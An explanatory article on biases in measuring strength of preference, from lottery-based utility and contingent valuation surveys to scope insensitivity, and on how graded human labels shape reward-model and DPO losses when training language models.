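# Biases in measuring strength of preference, and what they mean for graded feedback to language models

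## What is strength of preference, and how are people asked for it?

Strength of preference is how much more someone values one option than another. Economists have tried to measure it for decades, mostly to put a value on things nobody sells, such as clean water or an unspoiled coastline. Survey researchers deal with it whenever they ask people to rate something on a scale. AI chatbot developers now pay people to judge the responses of a language model (the program that writes a chatbot's answers), and they often want to know which response is better and by how much. They use these judgments to train the model, so flaws in the measurement can affect how it behaves.

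### Order and strength

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. This ranking is ordinal information, which gives only the order of the options. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Cardiff describe it equally well, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 1,000. The ranking fits a person who finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff and Amsterdam far worse, but also one who finds Bangkok barely better than Amsterdam. Distinguishing between these two people requires cardinal information, which also gives the relative sizes of the differences.

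Frank Ramsey proposed a way to get at those sizes in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that pays out Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. Adjust the probability until they no longer mind which they get. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok is worth 3/4 as well. (This assumes that people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, which economists call its expected utility.)

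The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ on where zero lies and how big a degree is, but they agree on which of two temperature gaps is larger. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit either, so a single number on it means nothing alone. Two people's scales also can't be compared without some further assumption. Both people might put Bangkok at 3/4, even if one would be miserable in Amsterdam and overjoyed in Cardiff while the other would dislike all three trips. Anyone who pools ratings from many people must make such an assumption, knowingly or not.

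To choose between certain outcomes, a person only needs to know which one they rank highest. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one coin flip yields options numbered 2 or 4 and another yields options numbered 0 or 5, where the numbers show only the order of preference. The first flip looks better because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. But if the 5 is relabeled as 10, the order stays the same and the second flip looks better, with an average of 5.

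The same difficulty arises in training a language model, which involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two comparisons in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling slip in one of them. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone would pick the same winner in each comparison, and a record of winners would count each as one win. Suppose a developer must choose between a model that fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100 on some scale, and a model that polishes two other answers, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model leads by two wins to one, but the first leads by 100 to 0.4 when the values are added up.

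Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no training method that sees only ordinal comparisons can always pick the most preferred of the available models. Ordinal data may well lead to the right model much of the time, but the theorem doesn't establish how often. They do show that training makes trade-offs of some sort. In one run, 27 of 100 examples held back from training had a larger error at the end than at the start, even though the overall error fell. That error measures how well the model fits people's choices, so the increase is only indirect evidence that the responses got worse.

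### Asking in money

Lottery questions are laborious, so surveys mostly use something simpler, such as asking about willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person says they would give, or does give, for a good or an improvement. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the usual wordings with a study of the landscape around Stonehenge. An open question asks for the maximum the respondent would pay each year, through higher taxes, for a described improvement. A payment card lists amounts, in this study from nothing to over £200, and the respondent picks one. A yes/no question asks whether the respondent would pay a single amount, such as £5. Researchers vary this amount at random across the sample and use the share of people who agree at each price to estimate the distribution of values. Some also ask about a second amount, such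 as £10 after a yes or £1 after a no.

The open question yields an exact figure for each person, but few people have ever put a price on a landscape. Many skip the question, answer zero in protest or name an enormous sum. A yes/no question is closer to deciding whether to buy something in a shop. But one answer shows only whether the person's value is above or below £5, so the survey needs more respondents and stronger statistical assumptions. The format also affects the measured values. The OECD reports that yes/no questions have produced substantially higher values than comparable open ones.

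WTP questions are usually part of a longer survey. In contingent valuation, researchers survey people about what they would pay for something not sold in a market. A typical questionnaire starts with questions about the respondent's attitudes and habits concerning the good. It then describes a proposed change, who would carry it out and how people would pay for it. The valuation question comes next, followed by questions about personal details such as income and age.

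One example is the survey on the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, described in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017). Interviewers met 3,656 randomly selected American adults face to face. They explained what the Gulf had been like before the spill, what the oil had damaged, and how a prevention program would work. The program would drill a relief well alongside each original well, so that crews could cap a blowout in days instead of months. Each respondent then heard what the program would cost their household in a one-time tax and voted for or against it. The researchers used the votes to estimate, conservatively, that the average household's WTP was $153. Multiplying this by the number of households the sample represented gave a total of $17.2 billion.

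Governments use surveys to value some losses because market prices don't capture them. When oil kills fish, the commercial fishermen's loss is roughly the missing catch times its price. But a person who lives far away and will never visit the coast may still care that it exists, and nothing they buy will show this. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska, Congress required rules for assessing such damage, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel of experts whether surveys could measure this kind of loss. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that surveys could give estimates reliable enough to be "the starting point of a judicial process" if they followed strict guidelines, preferably with a yes/no vote on a tax. They expected the two sides in a lawsuit to argue further from those estimates.

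The method has since become routine. US damage-assessment rules (eCFR) let officials choose contingent valuation where it is feasible and reliable for the incident. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains how to use similar surveys to value costs and benefits that have no price. The British government study *Applications of non-use values in the context of culture and heritage* used the same approach to estimate the Natural History Museum's value to people who do not visit it.

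Critics have never accepted the results. The OECD quotes the economist Jerry Hausman, who wrote in 2012 that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number" and that respondents invent their answers on the spot. Much of the dispute is about whether people already hold a value that a good question can bring out, or make one up because they are asked.

Whitfill and Slocum also used this format in AI, asking people what they would pay to move from one response to a better one, though nobody actually paid. They favor money because it has a ready-made unit, so an answer of $5 should count exactly five times as much as an answer of $1. That holds only if an extra dollar matters equally at every amount. Adding up answers from different people also requires some way to make the answers of rich and poor respondents comparable.

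### Ratings, graded comparisons and best-and-worst choices

Most feedback on AI responses doesn't involve money. A Likert rating scores a single response on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. It is quick, and the rater needs to read only one response. Whitfill and Slocum object that a response rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5. Strictly, no utility scale supports that kind of ratio, since none has a natural zero. A more serious problem is that nothing ensures the steps are equal. The difference between a 1 and a 2 might be whether the response is dangerous, while the difference between a 4 and a 5 might be a nicer closing sentence.

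A graded comparison shows people two options side by side and asks which is better and by how much. In AI feedback, the answer is a strength label, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Arrow and colleagues proposed a similar method in economics decades ago. They suggested that the government carefully value a few standard oil spills, then ask people whether they would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one. The standard spill was essential because it gave people a reference for judging "much more". Raters comparing two chatbot responses usually have no such reference, so each decides where "slightly" ends. People may also judge options differently when they see them side by side (joint evaluation) than when they see them one at a time (separate evaluation).

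Best-and-worst choices measure strength of preference without asking for grades. The respondent sees a small set of options, say four, and picks the best and the worst. Those two picks settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons, leaving open only the order of the middle two. After many overlapping sets, researchers estimate a score for each option from how often people chose it as best or worst. They infer strength of preference from these frequencies, assuming that people value an option more if they choose it more consistently.

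### How human judgments train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in those documents, including harmful and biased ones. Developers then steer it with human judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

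First, people compare responses to the same prompt, the request a user types in. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, so that the responses people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its starting version. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human comparisons.

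Developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. A gap of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means they choose it over 99% of the time. These scores look cardinal, but they reflect how consistently people choose. The spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice would both produce near-unanimous choices, and therefore similar gaps. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so nobody observes how often people would choose each one. A reward model can estimate that frequency from similar pairs, but it is still estimating how often a response wins.

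People give Likert ratings and strength labels in the first stage, when they judge responses. A developer can train the reward model to predict the ratings directly, or can keep only which of two responses was rated higher and discard the rest of the information. When fitting the reward model, the developer can use strength labels to require a larger score gap for "much better" than for "slightly better", or to give "much better" comparisons more weight.

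Whether the label measures the right thing depends partly on the instructions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes instructions for a language model judge, which count a preference as stronger when there is a large discrepancy between the responses and the chosen one is "clearly better", and as weak when the two are very similar. However, how clearly one response is better can differ from how much better it is. If two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, the correct one is clearly better, but only by a little. Two answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose are very similar, but the gap in value between them may be enormous.

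Researchers who built the early systems mostly preferred plain comparisons because they feared that numerical feedback would be noisy, poorly calibrated and tiring to give. Survey research partly supports those fears, having found three recurring faults. Scope insensitivity means that the value people state for a good rises too little, or not at all, when the amount of the good increases. Scale-use heterogeneity means that people differ in how they turn the same judgment into a number or category, with some rating everything higher and some spreading their answers more widely. Anchoring means that a previously seen number or answer shifts later judgments toward it, even when it is irrelevant.

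## How does a graded label change what a language model learns?

A reward model learns by adjusting its scores to fit people's judgments. A formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit, and each training step changes the reward model slightly to reduce the loss. A label such as "much better" can affect the finished model only through this formula. Developers have built such labels into the loss in several ways, and a wrong label does far more damage with some of them than with others.

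### The loss for a plain comparison

Suppose a rater compares two responses to a prompt $x$ and prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score the reward model gives a response, and $\Delta$ for the score gap:

$$\Delta = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers $y^+$ is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

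$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 and 1.31 for a gap of −1, where the reward model has the order wrong.

Training depends on how quickly the loss falls as the gap widens, which can be called the pull. For the plain loss, the pull is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. It is close to 1 when the order is badly wrong, 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so if everyone agrees on a pair, the loss keeps pushing its scores apart until training ends or judgments of other pairs counteract this.

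### Four ways to use a grade

The simplest option is to skip comparisons and fit Likert ratings directly. If a rater gives a response the rating $s$, the loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

In the NVIDIA study *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model this way on helpfulness ratings coded from 0 to 4. The gap between two responses is then the difference between their predicted ratings. The ratings lose some information about preference, since raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

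Margin loss keeps the comparison and subtracts a number $m$ from the gap, with a larger $m$ for a stronger preference:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team experimented with margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). With a margin of 3, training pushes the two responses' scores apart as strongly when they differ by 3 as it would without a margin when they are equal, so the margin is not a hard minimum for the difference.

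Scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, moves the number outside the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

This has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" comparison three times and a "slightly better" one once.

The remaining option is regression on a stated difference. If a rater says that one response is better by an amount $w$, the loss is

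$$L_{\text{difference}} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum use this loss with their willingness-to-pay answers. It is the only one of the three graded comparison losses with a fixed target, so if the gap grows larger than $w$, the loss pushes it back toward $w$.

These formulas also work in direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. The score gap becomes

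$$\Delta = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$ in answer to $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer picks. The gap $\Delta$ grows when training makes the preferred response more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than it was at the start. Inserting this $\Delta$ into the plain, margin, scaled or difference loss gives the DPO version of that loss. Ratings of single responses are harder to use with DPO, because the score it implies for a response includes an unknown constant for each prompt. The constant cancels only when one response's score is subtracted from that of another response to the same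 prompt.

### What one wrong grade does

Suppose one response is slightly better than another, so the right label is 1, and the reward model's current score gap is also 1. The rater ticks "much better", which the developer codes as 3. The table shows the pull toward a wider gap under the right label and under the wrong one. Its last two columns show the same for a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, with a gap of −3.

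| Loss | Gap 1, label 1 | Gap 1, label 3 | Gap −3, label 1 | Gap −3, label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| Squared error on the difference | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, since a developer can offset an overall factor by taking smaller training steps. At a gap of 1, the wrong label increases the pull by about three quarters under margin loss and triples it under scaled loss. Under squared error, the wrong label produces a strong correction for a pair that needed none. The plain loss is unaffected because it doesn't use the grade.

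How much a biased label matters depends on the choice of loss and the stage of training. Under margin loss, the pull can never exceed 1, so the grade hardly matters while the model's order is badly wrong and matters more once it is right. Under scaled loss, the wrong label triples the pull at every gap.

The losses also produce different scores when raters disagree. Suppose four out of five raters call response A much better than B, while the fifth calls B slightly better. If nothing else influences the scores, A ends up ahead by 1.4 under the plain loss, 2.2 under squared error, 2.5 under scaled loss and 4.1 under margin loss. The squared-error result is the average label, (4 × 3 − 1)/5. Random mistakes in the grades therefore tend to cancel out under squared error as more people answer, but a bias that all raters share remains.

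Each grade must also be given a number. Coding the three grades as 1, 2 and 3 is common, but INF-ORM, a reward model from 2024, used 1, 3 and 10, with another language model supplying the grades. These codings count "much better" as three or ten times "slightly better", although no rater gave either ratio. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses INF-ORM's numbers in what it calls a margin loss, although the formula is that of the scaled loss. With the 1, 3 and 10 coding, the mistake in the example would raise the pull at a gap of 1 from 0.27 to 2.69.

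*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticizes margin and scaled losses because the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose, but no similar model describes how they would produce the graded labels these losses use. The paper instead proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. It assumes that a rater senses some difference in quality, with some noise, and picks the label according to which cutoffs that difference passes. Training fits the cutoffs to the data along with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance what "much better" is worth. However, if raters apply "much better" to both moderate and enormous differences, the fitted cutoff will reflect that habit.

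### Why winners alone cannot settle trade-offs

Developers could avoid all these problems by recording only which response won. But Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method restricted to such data can always pick the most preferred model. Their proof uses only two models that differ on two prompts.

Suppose model A gives the better response to prompt 1 and model B gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree on the winner of every comparison, but one cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers model A overall, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model B. Their datasets are identical, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't make them differ. A training method that receives identical data has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

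The argument is hard to fault, but it depends on two restrictions. First, the data contain only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If a developer could also say whether the improvement on prompt 1 matters more than the one on prompt 2, we could tell the two developers apart from that answer, which is also ordinal. (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* collects labels of roughly this kind.) Second, the data treat each winner as fixed, with no randomness in how people choose. The next subsection discusses an objection that this restriction makes possible.

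Whitfill and Slocum also prove a positive result. If people state the true difference for every pair of responses to every prompt, squared-error regression followed by maximizing the average score finds the most preferred model. As with any utility scale, the unit doesn't matter, and neither does a constant added to every score for one prompt. If raters understated every difference by half, the method would still find the right model. The scores would weigh less against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a developer can adjust that penalty. Understating large differences more than small ones, however, can lead to the wrong model, because it changes the trade-offs between prompts.

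The medical example from the previous section shows how easily this can happen with three grades. Suppose one model fixes the dangerous medical answer, worth 100, and another polishes four other answers, worth 0.2 each. The first model should win by 100 to 0.8. Now suppose raters call the medical fix "much better" and each polished answer "slightly better". Coding those labels as 3 and 1 and adding them up gives the first model 3 and the second 4, so the wrong model wins. Coding "much better" as 10 would make the first model win here, but it would lose again if the second model polished eleven answers.

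### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

A defender of plain comparisons can reply that raters split when two responses are nearly equal and agree when one is far better, so the share who prefer a response would show how much better it is. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because these shares contain more information than a list of fixed winners.

It works only if people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance of choosing the better response with an extra term $q(x)$ for the noise on a prompt:

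$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)}\right)$$

Choices alone identify only the gap divided by the noise. A gap of 2 with a noise of 1 and a gap of 20 with a noise of 10 both lead 88% of people to choose the better response. Noise probably varies with the prompt. Many raters can't tell which of two drug doses is safe, but nearly all of them can spot a typo, so raters could easily agree more about the typo.

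Frequencies also make it hard to distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model with equal noise, a gap of 3 corresponds to about 95% agreement and a gap of 7 to about 99.9%. Five raters would most likely be unanimous in both cases, so telling the two apart would take many judgments of the same pair.

Real datasets don't come close to that. Khorasani and colleagues found that 6,764 of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 have only one pair of responses. Several people judged each pair, but the training data merge their answers into one label. The defender's reply is somewhat convincing for comparisons that are about equally easy to judge, but it offers little help with the trade-off between a typo and a medical error.

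### Comparing the losses on real labels

The best-known test of these losses is by Wang and colleagues (2024). They collected Likert ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses, which earlier public datasets didn't offer. Raters first scored each response on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Then they compared two responses by choosing one of seven options: either response was slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage raters from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences.

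Raters were told to choose "slightly better" for matters of taste and minor differences in clarity or formatting, but not if the responses differed in correctness. They were to choose "much better" when one response was correct and the other wasn't, when only one followed all the instructions, or when the two differed greatly in readability. The grade therefore depends on the kind of flaw that separates the responses, and only loosely on how much the flaw matters. For example, a wrong answer to a quiz question and a wrong drug dose get the same label.

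Three to five people judged nearly every pair. The researchers averaged the three closest answers and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three answers were more than two points apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs with unusually clean labels. The cleaning seems to have helped, since the accuracy score of one of their best reward models fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they put back the tasks with widely spread answers.

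They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Plain loss scored 91.5, margin loss 91.5 and scaled loss 92.7. A model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. When they used that model as the starting point for the comparison losses, the scores rose to 92.7 for plain loss, 93.0 for margin loss and 93.7 for scaled loss.

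Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. They suspect that margin loss does worse because it penalizes correct predictions. When the gap is 1 and the label is 3, the model has the order right, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for scaled loss. This explanation is incomplete, because margin loss still pushes that pair toward a wider gap in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from side effects on other pairs. They also argue that scaled loss should resist labeling errors, because raters mistake the winner more often when the difference is slight, and scaled loss gives those comparisons the least weight. That may be true of mistakes about the winner, but for mistakes about the strength of preference, the example above suggests the opposite, at least in relative terms.

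The 1.2-point lead is weak evidence for scaled loss. The researchers chose each model's learning rate and saved version by its RewardBench score, which inflates all the results and makes small differences less reliable. The lead came from harder chat questions and safety, while scaled loss did worse than plain loss on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). RewardBench also checks only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order. A model could do that every time even if the gaps between its scores were meaningless, so the test can't show whether the grades improved the trade-offs that motivated them.

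When the researchers trained language models directly with the DPO versions, the differences nearly vanished. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by another language model, plain DPO scored 52.8, margin DPO 52.6 and scaled DPO 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about three points. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, but all three versions improved on it in two other tests.

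These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, released a successor with 40,476 samples. It uses the same seven options and adds programming, science and 13 languages other than English. They called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models because top scores had passed 95% and features such as the formatting of math answers could give away the right choice.

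Grades in HelpSteer3 also differ by annotation company, which matters for any loss that uses them. Labels from one company cluster around "better" in either direction, while those from the company that handled the multilingual data cluster near zero. The HelpSteer3 paper suggests that the companies may train their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may be easier. Whatever the reason, scaled loss would give an average multilingual comparison less weight than an average one from the rest of the data.

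### Learning a noise scale for each prompt

The newest of these methods tries to deal with the noise directly. Khorasani and colleagues keep the margins of 1, 2 and 3 and add a learned scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. They call the method uncertainty-normalized margin DPO (UNM-DPO) and test two versions. In one, the scale divides only the score gap, and in the other it divides the gap and the margin together:

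$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{q(x)} - m\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{q(x)}\right)$$

For example, a "much better" label might have a margin of 3 on a prompt with a scale of 2. If the scale divides only the reward gap, the gap must reach 6 to clear the margin. If it divides both the gap and the margin, the threshold stays at 3, but the loss pushes the gap toward it less strongly.

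To learn the scale, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and train five temporary models, each on four of the groups. Each temporary model then produces score gaps for the group it wasn't trained on. The researchers use these gaps to train a small network that predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. A gap smaller than the margin tends to push the predicted scale up. The researchers then freeze the network and train the final model.

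This could reduce the effect of some wrong grades. In the earlier example, mislabeling a 1 as a 3 raised the pull under margin loss from 0.50 to 0.88. If the scale is 2 and divides both terms, the pull rises only from 0.25 to 0.37. But the network's only input is the prompt, so it can correct only for exaggeration typical of a kind of prompt. It would also reduce the effect of accurate "much better" labels on prompts that are hard for the temporary models, which may be the prompts where a developer most wants improvement.

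Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures human noise, and they prove that a single prompt's scale can be recovered only under particular conditions, such as when the same pair of responses appears with two different known margins. Only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 meet the conditions, and none in HelpSteer2 do. Even for those 12, the proof assumes exact values that the labels don't provide. In an earlier variant, they trained the network to predict how much annotators disagreed, but its predictions barely correlated with the actual disagreement (about 0.02 to 0.03). A model trained with one of those scales still beat plain DPO on a first set of 400 prompts, so better performance doesn't show that a method measures the noise.

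Length is another complication because DPO adds up the changes in probability over every word or word fragment in a response. Long responses can therefore reach a given gap with smaller changes per word. The researchers show mathematically that differences in length alone can make one prompt look noisier than another, so their strongest version averages the changes over the length of each response.

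The main test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model compared its answers to 800 prompts with those of a plain DPO model. SimPO, an earlier method that averages over length and ignores strength labels, is a useful comparison.

| Method | Uses grades | Averages over length | Learned scale | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | Yes | No | No | 54.8% |
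| UNM-DPO, scale dividing both terms (fitted on a smaller model) | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| Length-averaged UNM-DPO, scale held at 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| Length-averaged UNM-DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |

The learned scale clearly helped the length-averaged version, which beat its constant-scale counterpart in 57.7% of direct comparisons (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions with a different judge, the learned-scale version won 21.6% of comparisons against a stronger model's answers after a correction for length, compared with 17.8% for the constant-scale version and 16.4% for plain DPO. On HelpSteer2, with a 1-billion-parameter model, the learned-scale version and SimPO scored too closely to tell which was better. The main results come from a single training run per method, so the intervals don't account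 for variation between runs.

The evidence that the grades themselves help is weaker. Adding fixed margins to DPO raised its score slightly in the main test but lowered it slightly on AlpacaEval. SimPO, which doesn't use the grades, did better than DPO with fixed margins in the main test. No method in the table combines length averaging and a learned scale without also using grades, so the experiment can't show how much of the 65.3% came from people's answers about strength.

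## Do stated values grow with the size of what is valued?

Training on stated differences can go wrong if people understate large differences more than small ones. Researchers have argued for about forty years over whether people do this when they say what they would pay to protect nature. At a 1984 workshop, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented a graph of what people in Ontario said they would pay in extra taxes to protect fishing in the province's lakes. They seemed willing to pay almost as much to protect fishing in Muskoka, one small region, as in all of Ontario.

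Critics of contingent valuation have cited this finding ever since, but Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) estimated from the graph that people valued all of Ontario's lakes about 50% more than Muskoka's. Carson, an economist and one of the method's main defenders, considers this a clear difference. A critic could reply that 50% is small given how many more lakes the whole province has.

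### Testing for scope

A scope test compares what people would pay for a smaller and a larger amount of the same good. In a between-subject test, one random group values the smaller amount and another values the larger, and neither group knows about the other. In a within-subject test, each person values both. The survey passes if the average value is higher for the larger amount and the difference is statistically significant.

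Kahneman distrusted within-subject tests because someone who has just offered $20 for one lake may offer more for ten lakes only to seem consistent. Carson answers with a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the mineral towers that make the lake famous. So they weren't just following a rule that more water is worth more. Still, they could compare all three levels, which a person who sees only one cannot do.

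The adding-up test is stricter. Suppose a household would pay $60 to clean up a river and, once the river is clean and the $60 is gone, another $40 to clean up a lake. It should then pay exactly $100 for both at once:

$$\text{WTP}(A) + \text{WTP}(B \mid A) = \text{WTP}(A \text{ and } B)$$

Here $\text{WTP}(B \mid A)$ is the value of $B$ to someone who already has $A$ and has paid for it. Without this condition, the household might value the lake at $55, because a clean lake is worth more to people who have no clean river. The two separate answers would then add up to $115 without being inconsistent. But if the household said $90 for the river, $90 for the lake once it had the river, and $100 for both, the answers would contradict each other. They would still pass an ordinary scope test, since $100 is more than $90.

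Scope elasticity measures how fast values grow. It is the percentage change in WTP divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. For two amounts $q_0$ and $q_1$, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, give the formula

$$E = \frac{(\text{WTP}_1 - \text{WTP}_0)\,/\,\overline{\text{WTP}}}{(q_1 - q_0)\,/\,\bar{q}}$$

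where the bars stand for the average of the two values. An elasticity of 1 means that value grows in proportion to the amount, and 0 means that it doesn't grow at all. At 0.4, a 10% increase in the good raises its value by 4%.

### Rescue equipment and dying birds

Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a fuller experiment in 1992. In a short telephone survey, everyone heard the same description of public services, from education to roads. One group then said what they would pay for better environmental services, how much of that was for disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster preparedness share was for rescue equipment and trained personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. Carson reproduces the average answers, shown here with medians in brackets.

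| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The three groups' first answers averaged $136, $152 and $123. These averages did not differ significantly, although each group's good was supposed to include the next group's. Within the first group, the average fell from $136 for the broadest good to $14 for the narrowest. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that one good cause gave about as much satisfaction as another.

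The experiment is a weaker test of scope than it looks. Carson points out that people had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness. The median first answer for the smallest good was also half that for the other two, and groups of about 70 people are too small to detect a moderate difference when a few very large answers pull up the averages. But the experiment shows that people can value the same equipment at $14 or $123 depending on the questions that come before it. Carson replies that economic theory predicts large order effects, since people who have already committed money to a larger package have less left and need the next item less.

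In the best-known study, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls about a program to save migratory birds from dying in oil-holding ponds. Different groups read that it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average WTP was $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The questionnaire also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so people who went by the percentages saw three small amounts. When Carson reanalyzed the data without the most extreme answers, WTP rose significantly with the percentage saved. Even then, the averages didn't rise at every step, and he accepts that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

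Schkade and Payne repeated the bird survey with people who thought aloud as they answered. The three groups, of about 30 people each, gave average answers of $84, $62 and $122. A standard test found no significant difference, but it ignored that the groups were ordered by number of birds. Carson took the order into account and found a significant increase. Under his fitted equation, a typical person would pay roughly twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

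Exxon sponsored both bird studies after the Exxon Valdez spill, as well as a study of wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountain states. The wilderness researchers concluded that people valued three areas of different sizes about equally. But in the same data, one group valued a single area at $29 on average, and another valued all 57 areas, about ten times the acreage, at $79.

### Do most surveys pass?

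Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two of the method's leading critics, wrote in 1994 that they knew of no quantitative tests besides Kahneman's and Exxon's. They thought people's answers were insensitive to amount mainly because people had no real preferences about the goods. Carson responded with a list of 31 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts. The studies covered subjects ranging from waiting times in Britain's National Health Service to the risk that North Carolina's sea turtles would die out. He blamed the few failures on small samples, confusing descriptions, hurried surveys in malls or by telephone, and programs that people didn't believe would work.

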